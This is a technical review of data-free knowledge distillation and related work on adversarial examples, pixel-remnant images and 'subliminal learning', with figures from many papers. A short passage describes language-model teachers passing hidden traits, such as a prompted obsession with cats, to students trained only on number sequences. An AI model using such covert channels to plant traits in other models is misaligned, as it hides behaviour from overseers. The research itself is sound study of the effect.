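People and other classifiers can misjudge generated images, so a more practical test is to train a new network on the images and measure its accuracy on real photographs. Researchers do this in data-free distillation, where a student network learns from a trained teacher without the teacher's training data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of such students has ranged from under 14% to over 95%, depending mainly on how the images were made.

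### Copying a teacher without its data

In distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities for an image, not just its label. If the teacher gives class k probability p_k and the student gives it q_k, training reduces the loss

KL = Σ p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. The smaller probabilities are useful because they show which classes the teacher finds similar, but a confident teacher makes them tiny. Researchers therefore usually divide the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax. In the three-digit example, logits of 6, 1 and −1 give probabilities of 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1%. At a temperature of 3, they become 77.8%, 14.7% and 7.5%.

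The original image set may be private, commercially valuable or too large to share. Since the teacher returns probabilities for any input, a student could in principle train on anything, even random noise, but what it learns from such inputs may not carry over to real images.

### DeepInversion

The best-known method is DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dreaming to Distill*. It starts with a batch of random noise images, gives each one a target class, and changes the pixels to reduce the loss

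L = −log p_y + a·R_TV + b·R_size + c·R_feature

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The terms do the following:

- −log p_y falls as the teacher's probability for the target class rises. On its own, this is plain activation maximisation.
- R_TV penalises differences between the image and copies of it shifted by one pixel, which makes the image smoother.
- R_size penalises large pixel values.
- R_feature compares activations inside the teacher with statistics from its training.

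The last term uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer by a mean and a variance. The teacher stores a running average of both from its training, so anyone who has the network also has a rough summary of how real images activated it. If m_l and v_l are the stored means and variances for layer l, and μ_l and s_l are those for the generated batch, then

R_feature = Σ ‖μ_l − m_l‖ + Σ ‖s_l − v_l‖

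with both sums running over the layers.

A channel that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour shows why this pulls images towards the data. If pixels have a variance of 1 and neighbouring pixels in photographs have a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a variance of 0.1, compared with 2 in random noise. Matching the stored variance would therefore penalise noise heavily, even if the teacher classified it with complete confidence. A deeper channel might respond to fur, which appears in only some of the training photographs. A search for "cat" images could raise the cat score by covering every image with fur, but this would push the channel's mean too high.

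*Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) matched the statistics of one part of the network at a time. Matching only the deepest part gave students almost the same accuracy as matching every part, while matching the early layers barely helped. In deep layers, the statistics of individual images cluster by class, whereas in early layers the classes overlap. Realistic high-level features are therefore much more useful than realistic texture.

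Matching the statistics doesn't guarantee realistic images. A ResNet-50 stores 53,120 means and variances, while each batch of 1,216 ImageNet-sized images that Yin and colleagues generated contains about 183 million pixel values, so many unnatural batches would match equally well. The matching term also applies to the batch as a whole, so other images can offset an odd one.

### What students learned from each kind of image

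Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 students from scratch on images made with different parts of the loss. The table shows the students' accuracy on real test photographs for three teacher-student pairs. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Images used for training | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise optimised for the class score | 13.6% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
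| Class score, smoothness and size | 36.6% | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DeepInversion | 84.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| DeepInversion with a disagreement term | 90.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| The teacher itself | 92.3% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

Adding the feature term raised the new networks' accuracy by 44 to 61 percentage points. The teacher's label can't explain the difference, because the search optimises for the target class in every version. This is direct evidence that images far from the data can make poor training material even when a classifier labels them with high confidence.

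A further test confirms that the statistics supply the missing information. Yin and colleagues replaced the stored values for VGG-11 with ones calculated from a small number of real training images. A student reached 61.8% accuracy with statistics from one image and 83.6% with statistics from 100, close to the 84.4% from the stored values in the same test. The method is "data-free" in that it uses no training images, but the statistics still give it information about them.

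Adding the feature term also made the images easier for other networks to recognise. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave the intended label to all the images generated from it, with or without the term. Four other networks gave that label to 7% to 28% of the images made without the term and 80% to 94% of those made with it.

On ImageNet, the generated images were useful for training, but less useful than photographs. Yin and colleagues used a teacher that was 77.3% accurate and trained students with the same architecture for 90 epochs on each set of images.

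| Training images | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| 215,000 ImageNet photographs | 76.1% |
| 127,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes | 72.3% |
| 140,000 DeepInversion images | 68.0% |
| 215,000 images from the generative model BigGAN | 64.0% |

COCO photographs worked better for training students than images optimised to match the teacher's training data, even though the photographs were not part of that data. The best DeepInversion student reached 73.8%, but it isn't comparable with the others because it trained for 250 passes and also used blends of pairs of images.

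Poor images do less harm when the student has already been trained on the task, because it only has to preserve its features rather than learn them from the images. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues copied an ImageNet network, then trained the copy to recognize 200 bird species as well, using generated images to maintain its accuracy on the original classes. Its ImageNet accuracy afterwards was 56.0% with images made without the feature term, 65.5% with DeepInversion images and 68.1% with real photographs.

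The images don't have to look realistic to people to be useful for training. Yin and colleagues compared their method, DeepInversion, with DAFL, which trains a generator to make images that the teacher labels confidently, that strongly activate its last features and that cover the classes evenly. They describe DAFL's images as unrecognisable and similar to fooling images, but a ResNet-18 trained on them reached 92.2%, slightly above the 91.4% for DeepInversion without the disagreement term.

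### Searching for disagreement

Generated images can also be too similar to one another. Once a student has learned from a thousand almost identical cats, another one teaches it little. The disagreement term therefore rewards images on which the teacher and the current student give different probabilities. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = ½ KL(p_T, M) + ½ KL(p_S, M)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and M is their average. JS is 0 when the two networks agree exactly and 0.69 when they put all their probability on different classes. In one case, generated images of handheld computers began to include hands, which the earlier images had lacked.

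Many later methods train a generator to produce images on which the student and the original classifier disagree. The generator and student are trained in turns. The generator changes its images to increase the disagreement, and the student learns to reduce it. This keeps producing new images, but increasing disagreement does not in itself favour realistic ones.

The earlier classifier with two inputs, s and n, shows how the search can drift. In all the real data, n is 0. Suppose the teacher's logit is 2s + 2n and the student's is 2s − n. The two networks agree on the real data, but their logits differ by 3n elsewhere. A generator trained to increase disagreement would therefore change n and move the images off-manifold. The student would then learn the teacher's arbitrary response to n, which in this example neither helps nor harms it on real inputs. A deep network, however, may lose some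 accuracy on real data by fitting the teacher's behaviour elsewhere.

Most current methods add other terms to the generator's loss, including the match to batch-normalisation statistics, but still produce poor images. In *CAE-DFKD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that generators trained against a CIFAR-100 teacher made some images whose top probability was at most 10%. These images had no clear content, and their share varied greatly between classes. Blending pairs of images, a common way to improve training on photographs, lowered student accuracy from 77.5% to 77.1%.

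### The out-of-distribution trap

Drift becomes a serious problem if the teacher behaves badly on purpose away from its intended data. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, studied teachers trained to work on one collection of images and fail on another. Developers can use this kind of training to restrict what others do with a model. Its loss is

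L = L_task − min(1, α · L_out · L_feat)

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the intended images. L_out measures how much the teacher's outputs differ between the two collections, and L_feat does the same for its internal features. A further term gives every image in the unwanted collection the same decoy label.

One teacher was trained to classify photographs of house numbers and to give CIFAR-10 photographs the decoy label. It was 93.4% accurate on house numbers and gave every CIFAR-10 photograph the decoy label. Hong and colleagues then trained students with several data-free methods, including NAYER, whose generator starts from numerical encodings of the class names.

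Two parts of the generator's loss drew it towards the unwanted images. One used the means and variances stored in the teacher, which described a mixture because the teacher's training batches had contained both kinds of image. The other rewarded disagreement between the student and teacher, which favoured the unwanted images because a student that had learned only the intended task would disagree strongly with the teacher on them. When the teacher had been trained to classify CIFAR-10 and reject digits, the generated images combined features of digits and CIFAR-10 images. Images generated from an ordinary CIFAR-10 teacher looked more like the real photographs.

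To repair this, Hong and colleagues make small adversarial changes to each generated image and train the student only on the images whose teacher-assigned label changes. The unwanted images form a separate cluster far from the teacher's decision boundary, so these changes rarely alter their labels but easily alter those of the intended images. In the full version, they also train the student to disagree with the teacher on the images whose labels stay the same.

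| Network | Accuracy on house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs given the decoy label |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (VGG-13) | 93.4% | 100% |
| Student trained with NAYER | 6.4% | 100% |
| With the filter | 91.2% | 67.5% |
| With the filter and deliberate disagreement | 89.2% | 0% |

The student trained without the filter gave every CIFAR-10 photograph the decoy label and scored below the 10% expected from guessing, so it probably gave that label to everything. The filter worked less well when the teachers had to classify CIFAR-10 and reject digits. It raised the accuracy of NAYER's student from 10.6% to 70.4% for one pair of networks and from 49.4% to 61.2% for another, but both teachers scored over 91%.

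A student can be accurate on real data and still be caught by the trap. A student trained with another method, DFQ, kept 89.1% accuracy on house numbers but gave every CIFAR-10 photograph the decoy label. Removing the batch-normalisation term makes the method favour the unwanted images less, but according to Hong and colleagues it also lowers image quality and so the student's accuracy.

### Pushing noise away from the boundary

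DeepInversion needs the teacher's weights, but a company may only let people submit images and see the resulting label. Wang (2021) proposed a method for this case in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*. It starts with random noise and moves each image away from the teacher's decision boundaries:

1. Take a noise image, and several others to which the teacher gives different labels.
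2. Search along the line to each of these images for the point where the label changes.
3. Test many small random changes around that point. The average of those that change the label, minus those that don't, gives an estimate of the direction across the boundary.
4. Use this direction to find a closer point on the boundary, and repeat until the distance stops shrinking.
5. Move the original image directly away from the nearest boundary point found, and return to step 2.

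The distances then replace the teacher's hidden probabilities. If r_j is the distance to the boundary with class j, and S is the sum of 1/r_j over the other classes, the image's own class gets a logit of 1/S and class j gets (1/r_j)/S². For distances of 2 and 4, the image's own class gets a probability of 48.7%, and the other two classes get 31.2% and 20.0%. Doubling both distances raises the probability of the image's own class to 63.3%. Nearby classes therefore get more probability than distant ones, and images far from every boundary get more confident labels.

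Wang argues that training pushes real examples away from the boundaries, so real examples should lie farther from a boundary than noise does. Even if that is true, an image far from a boundary need not resemble the data, as the one-dimensional example with logit 3x showed. Hong and colleagues make the opposite assumption, and their filter discards images far from a boundary. Their teachers are unusual, but they show that distance from a boundary doesn't reliably indicate closeness to the data.

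In one version of the experiments, Wang applied the same kind of distance-based labels to real training images. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, students reached 78.3% using real images and 59.5% using the noise that Wang had pushed away from the boundaries. The gap was smaller on MNIST, at 99.5% compared with 96.5%. Since both versions get their labels from boundary distances, most of the difference probably comes from the images.

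Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, report these figures alongside a newer method of their own. They estimate that Wang's method needed at least 4.4 billion queries to the CIFAR-10 teacher. The newer method has access to the teacher's logits but not its weights, and used about 200 million queries for the same pair of networks. Its student reached 78.4%, compared with 84.8% for a student trained on real data.

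The new method is activation maximisation with an estimated gradient. It starts from smooth colour gradients, tests how a few random changes affect the class probability, and moves towards those that raise it. It stops at 99.9% confidence. The random changes are also smooth because the method enlarges them from grids of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 values. It uses no feature term or generative model.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-34 teacher reached 88.0% accuracy when trained on 40,000 of these images, and 91.3% with 200,000. Students trained on real data reached about 94%. With the same two architectures, Yin and colleagues got 13.6% from noise optimised for the class score, and 30.0% after adding smoothness. So the feature term isn't essential, and images made by raising a class score don't always give accuracy as low as optimised noise did.

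Mukherjee and colleagues changed several things and did not test which of them mattered. Besides starting from smooth images, they altered each generated image differently at every pass, using random rotations, colour changes, blurring and other operations, and computed new teacher logits each time, which gave the student up to 200 variations of every image. They also trained the student to match the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities. Their accuracy figures may be slightly high, because they report each student's best test-set result over all the passes.

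When they stopped the search at 60% confidence instead of 99.9%, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.5%. Longer searches may add more of the features the teacher uses, even if the images still don't look like photographs.

### Borrowing from generative models and language

By 2026, some of the strongest methods take information about images from other trained models. In *PRISM*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Stable Diffusion, the model that DiG-IN also searches. They guide it with the teacher in two ways. One is the familiar match to stored means and variances. The other lowers an energy

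E = −α · log(exp(z₁/α) + … + exp(z_K/α))

where z₁ to z_K are the teacher's logits and α is a temperature. The energy falls as the overall level of the logits, which the softmax cancels, rises. The method assumes that this level is higher for images like the training data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that, although Stable Diffusion already keeps the images fairly realistic.

A language model also writes varied captions, which prevents some mistakes. The ImageNet class "papillon" is a small dog, but an earlier method generated butterflies because the name is French for butterfly. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, varied captions alone raised student accuracy from 77.9% to 82.9%. Guidance from the teacher alone helped about as much, and using both raised accuracy to 83.5%.

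Variety also mattered more than keeping every image close to the data. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, as measured by a network's features, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. GenQ is another method based on a diffusion model.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAYER | 96.7% | 51.2% | 72.1% |
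| GenQ | 73.5% | 60.8% | 80.1% |
| PRISM | 81.6% | 66.0% | 83.5% |

NAYER's images were the most likely to resemble real ones, but they covered only about half the data, and the student trained on them did worst. Distance from the data is therefore only one reason that generated images make poor training material. However, three methods are too few to separate the effect of coverage from other differences. For example, PRISM and GenQ use Stable Diffusion, which learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures, so their students benefit indirectly from real photographs.

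Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, replace batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which stores no statistics of the training data. UniDFKD, the method in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, uses two other sources of information instead. A language model describes each class, and the encoded descriptions guide every stage of the generator. The generator also learns to place the evidence for a class near the centre of the image on average, as photographers tend to do. The student learns to match both the teacher's probabilities and the location of the evidence behind them.

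He and colleagues report that this beats NAYER by an average of 17.2 percentage points when the teacher and student have similar designs, and by 24.5 points when they differ. The rule about the centre suits datasets such as ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object, but may be less useful for medical scans or crowded scenes.

### The remaining gap to real data

On small images, the best students now nearly match those trained on real data. The table combines results from PRISM, Zhang and colleagues, and Mukherjee and colleagues. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

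| Dataset | Teacher and student | Real data | Data-free | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.1% | CAE-DFKD |
| CIFAR-10, teacher's weights hidden | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 91.3% | ZOPGA-KD |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 77.1% | 77.8% | CAE-DFKD |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 64.9% | 64.7% | CAE-DFKD |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 69.3% | CAE-DFKD |
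| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 65.1% | PRISM |

A data-free student can score higher than one trained on real data because it learns from the teacher's full probabilities, while the other appears to learn from ordinary labels. But PRISM's ImageNet student also had a disadvantage, since it had only 140,000 images, about a ninth as many as the full training set.

ImageNet results vary widely between experiments. NAYER scored 68.9% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues but 38.6% in the one by He and colleagues, who used smaller networks and limited each method to 140,000 images. The gap to real data on ImageNet is about five or six points in the best published results, but can be around 30 for methods with no outside source of images.

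A student can match another's accuracy on the original task without learning equally useful features. Zhang and colleagues retrained students distilled on CIFAR-100 to label every pixel in photographs of rooms. On a measure of overlap with the correct areas, a student trained on real data scored 34.1, one trained with NAYER scored 31.8, and one trained with the group's own method scored 33.8.

### Confidence as closeness to real examples

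All these methods start with a teacher's output and add something to keep the images near the data. Meister and Nguyen (2023), in *Conformalised data synthesis*, instead define confidence by closeness to real examples. Their method requires the original data, so it is meant to enlarge a small dataset rather than replace a missing one.

They first reduce each example to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar examples close together, and lay a fine grid over the resulting plane. They also set aside 40% of the training examples for calibration. Every example and grid point gets a strangeness score for a class, which is the sum of its distances to the five nearest remaining examples of that class. A grid point's confidence for the class is then

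p = (number of calibration examples in the class that are at least as strange + 1) / (number of calibration examples in the class + 1)

If a class has 99 calibration examples and 30 are at least as strange as the grid point, p is 0.31. The method keeps every grid point whose p exceeds a threshold, often 0.1 or 0.2, and adds it to the training set labeled with that class. A point far from all the examples would get a p of only 0.01, no matter how confident a classifier was about it.

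This safeguard fails when a class has very few examples. In one of Meister and Nguyen's tests on simulated data, the smaller class had only six calibration examples, so p could never fall below 1/7, or about 0.14. Because the threshold was 0.1, every point on the grid qualified as a member of that class. The theory guarantees that the regions include most real examples, but it doesn't limit how many wrong points they include.

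Meister and Nguyen report gains of up to 61 percentage points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall for each class. The largest gain was on a mushroom dataset with nine edible examples for every poisonous one. The network trained on the original data never correctly identified a poisonous mushroom and scored 34%. After the method added about 1.7 million data points, the score rose to 95%. On MNIST, adding 1.2 million data points to 500 digits raised the score from 21% to 79%.

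These baselines are very weak. Meister and Nguyen trained each network for at most ten passes through its data. Ten passes through 500 digits is very little training, and the enlarged set contains about 2,400 times as many examples. They did not give both networks the same amount of training by repeating the original digits, so much of the gain may come from training for longer. Even with all 60,000 digits, the original network scored only 82%, whereas LeNet correctly labelled more than 99% of test digits from the full images. Adding synthetic points to the 60,000 digits gave scores between 81% and 83%.

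Meister and Nguyen compared the conformal method with kernel density estimation, a standard way to sample new points near existing ones. Both methods added the same number of points, which partly controls for the amount of training. On the 500 digits, density estimation scored 62% and the conformal method 79%, so about 41 of the 58 percentage points gained over the original data don't require the conformal definition of confidence. The remaining 17 may reflect a real advantage, but density estimation's accuracy depends on how widely it spreads the new points, and Meister and Nguyen set that spread by a rule of thumb instead of tuning it for accuracy.

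## What a new network learns from patterns people cannot see

A student trained on DAFL's images, which people can't recognise, reached over 90% accuracy on real photographs. Researchers have tested three possible sources of the student's information about real photographs: the pixels, the teacher's full list of output probabilities, and the initial random weights, if the teacher and student started with the same ones.

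### Training on images that all look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set in which the labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on real photographs.
2. Choose a target class t for each training photograph x.
3. Search within a distance ε of x for the image x′ to which the classifier gives the lowest loss for t.
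4. Label x′ as t, and add it to the new training set.

They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, ε was 0.5, so the altered images looked almost identical to the originals.

In one version, each target was random, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, so that every cat might be labeled "deer". Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

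| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more surprising because a network that learned from the visible content would classify every real cat as a deer and get almost everything wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have linked the faint pattern in the altered cats to the label "deer", and a similar pattern must occur in real photographs of deer.

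Random targets give weaker evidence, because even a small change can add a trace of ordinary, robust features of the new class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this with a linear classifier that used only ten features, all hard to alter with small changes. After training on the random-target images, it labelled 23.5% of real photographs correctly, so these traces explain at least part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets it scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

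### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues explain the results with what they call non-robust features. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any number f(x) computed from the image, scaled to have a mean of 0. It is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

is positive, which means that the feature tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative.

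Suppose every image has a strong feature r and a faint feature n. Both are positive for cats and negative for dogs, with r = ±1 and n = ±0.1. An attacker who can change each by 0.2 can turn a cat's n from 0.1 to −0.1, but can lower its r only to 0.8. If the attacker flips the sign of n in every image and swaps the labels, n still matches the labels in the way it does in real images, but r now has the opposite sign. A new network can fit this training set perfectly with either feature, but it will classify every real image correctly if it uses n and incorrectly if it uses r.

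The result would be different if n were 0 in all real images, as in the earlier example of a classifier with an untrained weight. An attack could still exploit n, but a network that learned to rely on n could not use it to classify real images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that adversarial examples can't all come from quirks unrelated to the data.

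Non-robust features, unlike leftover starting weights, could also explain why many networks mislabel the same adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one ResNet-50, then trained five network designs on the altered images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that scored best on real photographs.

In a related experiment, researchers started from an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until an ordinary network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a chosen training image. They gave the result the chosen image's label, although it still looked mostly like the unrelated photograph. Networks trained on such images were accurate on real photographs, even when their design differed from the network used to make the images.

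These tests can't show whether a non-robust feature belongs to deer or only to this collection's photographs of deer, because the test photographs come from the same collection. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) addresses the related question of whether such features are real aspects of the world.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Other adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by searching for a change that fools one network but not others trained on the same task. The search lowers

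L(x′, t) + average of Lᵢ(x′, y)

where L is the loss of the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class, and the Lᵢ are the losses of ten other ResNet-18s. A pattern that other networks also associate with the target class would raise the second term, so the search avoids it.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 2.5 in length, five times the limit in the original experiment. Each class's target was the next class on the list.

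| Measurement | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fooled the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Attacks that also fooled a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Real photographs that a network trained on the altered images labelled correctly | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Real photographs that it gave the next class's label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned from their visible content, and so learned the wrong labels. These images fooled the original network as easily as the others did, so a classifier's response to an image doesn't show whether another network can learn anything from it.

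The comparison slightly favours Nakkiran's conclusion. The second term rewards any change that raises the other networks' confidence in the correct class, so the search may strengthen the original content as well as avoid features of the target class. This strengthening may account for some of the 70.8%.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no useful fragile pattern. The task was to tell white images from black ones, with slight noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong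 labels had made it fragile.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing a network's quirks will therefore not be enough to make it robust. They also note that Nakkiran's images rarely fool other networks and teach a new one almost nothing, which fits the relationship they had found across the five designs.

They add that networks trained on their fixed-target images rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible content, but this seems to depend on the attack. Nakkiran used a standard attack that limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. The new network labelled 23.7% of real photographs correctly and gave 40.4% the next class's label, so it relied more on the visible content.

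### Images with 95% of their pixels missing

Real photographs also contain patterns that networks can use and people can't. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found them by deleting pixels instead of altering them:

1. Blank out each remaining pixel in turn, and measure the network's confidence in its original label.
2. Permanently delete the pixel whose loss lowers that confidence least.
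3. Repeat until only 5% of the pixels remain, or 51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image.

The networks were slightly more confident about these remnants than about the full photographs. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on remnants of the training images and tested them on remnants of the test images. For comparison, they also kept a random 5% of each image's pixels.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
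|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| Selected 5% | Full | 21.0% | 20.9% | 41.6% |

Four people shown only some of the pixels from each of 100 test images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown full images in earlier work. On ImageNet, a new Inception network trained on 10% of each image's pixels scored 71.4% on test images reduced in the same way, while a standard Inception network scores about 77% on full images.

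Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain enough of the dataset's real statistical patterns for high accuracy. But a trained network also chose which pixels to keep in the test images, and that choice may reveal its prediction. Suppose a photograph is half blue and half brown, and the network keeps blue pixels when it predicts "airplane" and brown ones when it predicts "horse". A new network could then infer the prediction from the remnant's colour, even though the photograph contains both colours. There are about 2²⁸⁸ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, far more than needed to encode one of ten classes.

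Results from pairing different network designs support this explanation. A ResNet-20 trained and tested on pixels that a ResNet-18 had selected scored 94.9%, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet-20 trained and tested on full photographs. Deleting 95% of a photograph can't add information about the object in it, so the extra accuracy probably came from the ResNet-18's choice of pixels.

Networks trained on full photographs also mislabelled most remnants selected by another network. One ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94.8% of the remnants it had selected, but another ResNet-18 labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network could rely on. The same result would also be expected if the selection encodes one network's prediction.

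The low scores on full images are inconclusive, because full images look very different from the remnants used in training. Networks trained on random pixels also scored only 26% to 39% on full images. The random remnants give clearer evidence about the pixels themselves, because they were selected without using a network. About 51 scattered pixels were enough for roughly 50% accuracy.

### Learning digits from noise

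In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student network can learn to classify digits from images that contain no information about digits. This was a simple version of an effect they had found in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which a teacher model prompted to be obsessed with cats sometimes passed the trait to a student trained only on number sequences the teacher had generated.

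Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment 100 times:

1. Give the teacher and student the same random starting weights. Both are fully connected networks with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 MNIST digits, using only its ten digit outputs.
3. Train the student on 60,000 images of random noise to match the teacher's probabilities over the three spare outputs.
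4. Test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The student's training data contains no digits or digit labels, and nothing trains its digit outputs directly. Its accuracy averaged 55.3%, with individual runs between 26.3% and 76.0%. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports 54.3% with a wider network.

The spare outputs are informative because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Training the teacher on digits changes those layers, which changes the spare outputs for every input, including noise. The spare outputs' own weights get no gradient during this training, so they keep their starting values, like the weights on MNIST's always-black corner pixels.

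A short calculation shows why the same starting weights help. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's spare outputs on a noise image differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which those outputs change with each weight. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

η · JᵀJΔ

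where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never leads away from the teacher's weights, whatever the image shows. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single small step.

Kitkana and Arora checked whether the effect lasts through a whole training run. They compared the gradient for matching the spare outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average similarity was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075). When they removed the shared part from each update, the student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, though it matched the spare outputs as well as before. This test may overstate the effect, because they left in place the updates that worked against digit classification.

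### Different starting weights

The student learns almost nothing about digits if its starting weights are unrelated to the teacher's. Chauhan and Shah moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 stages, and the student's accuracy fell smoothly to chance. Giving the two networks different output layers cut accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. This drop is unsurprising because the student's digit outputs get no training, so they can work only if they start out like the teacher's. When only the weights for the three spare outputs differed, accuracy was still 38.0%.

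A teacher can also move too far from a shared starting point for its student to learn from it. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.0003, the teacher was 94.8% accurate on digits, but its student scored 10.4%. Averaging the spare outputs of several teachers with different starting weights also reduced the student's accuracy, to 34.8% with two teachers and 19.8% with five.

Chauhan and Shah estimate that the spare outputs contained about 1.8 bits of information about the digit in all these cases, and conclude that the student needs similar weights to use that information. The accuracy figures support this conclusion, but the estimate supports it less than it seems to, because Chauhan and Shah measured it on real digits, which the student never receives.

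More outputs also help. The student's accuracy rose to about 92.6% with roughly half as many spare outputs as units in a hidden layer.

### Single labels and full outputs

All these students matched several output probabilities per image. A hard label names only one class, so it contains much less information. For example, if a linear classifier with logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has logits of 1 at (1, 0) and −2 at (0, 1), then w₁ is 1 and w₂ is −2. The hard labels at those points show only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative.

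Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, compared training on hard labels with training on a teacher's full outputs. They gave random points in a plane one of three random labels, so that the teacher could only memorise them, and trained it until it got every label right. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest, which only the teacher had seen. Students trained on hard labels were right about 30% of the time, no better than guessing, while those trained on the teacher's full outputs were right about 50% of the time.

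The benefit depends on the temperature used to soften the teacher's outputs. In another test, the teacher was a small transformer that had memorised sums in modular arithmetic. At a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of these sums could answer all the others the teacher had memorised. At 0.1, the outputs were almost hard labels, and a student's performance no longer depended on which teacher it had.

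Matching more of a teacher's outputs does not always pass on more of its traits to the student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that, in one small language model, a preference for bears passed on most strongly when the student matched only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens, out of 50,304.

Hard labels can still transfer a great deal when the teacher has learned a general rule instead of isolated facts. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) ran a digit classifier on a standard collection of clothing pictures and kept only its top label for each one, so a dress might become an "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91.0% of real MNIST digits. A label with ten possible classes contains at most 3.3 bits, so the 60,000 labels contained at most about 25 kilobytes of information about the digit classifier.

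In another test, Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10 and kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs, with the first network's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. Wallace argues that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from a trained network's errors, which reveal what that network has learned.

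Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this but say that the errors must reflect useful features. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may misclassify a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that error learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They point out that the labels on Nakkiran's images also matched the original network's predictions, yet a new network trained on those images learned the wrong classes.

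### What this means for generated samples

The table compares what probably carried the information in each experiment.

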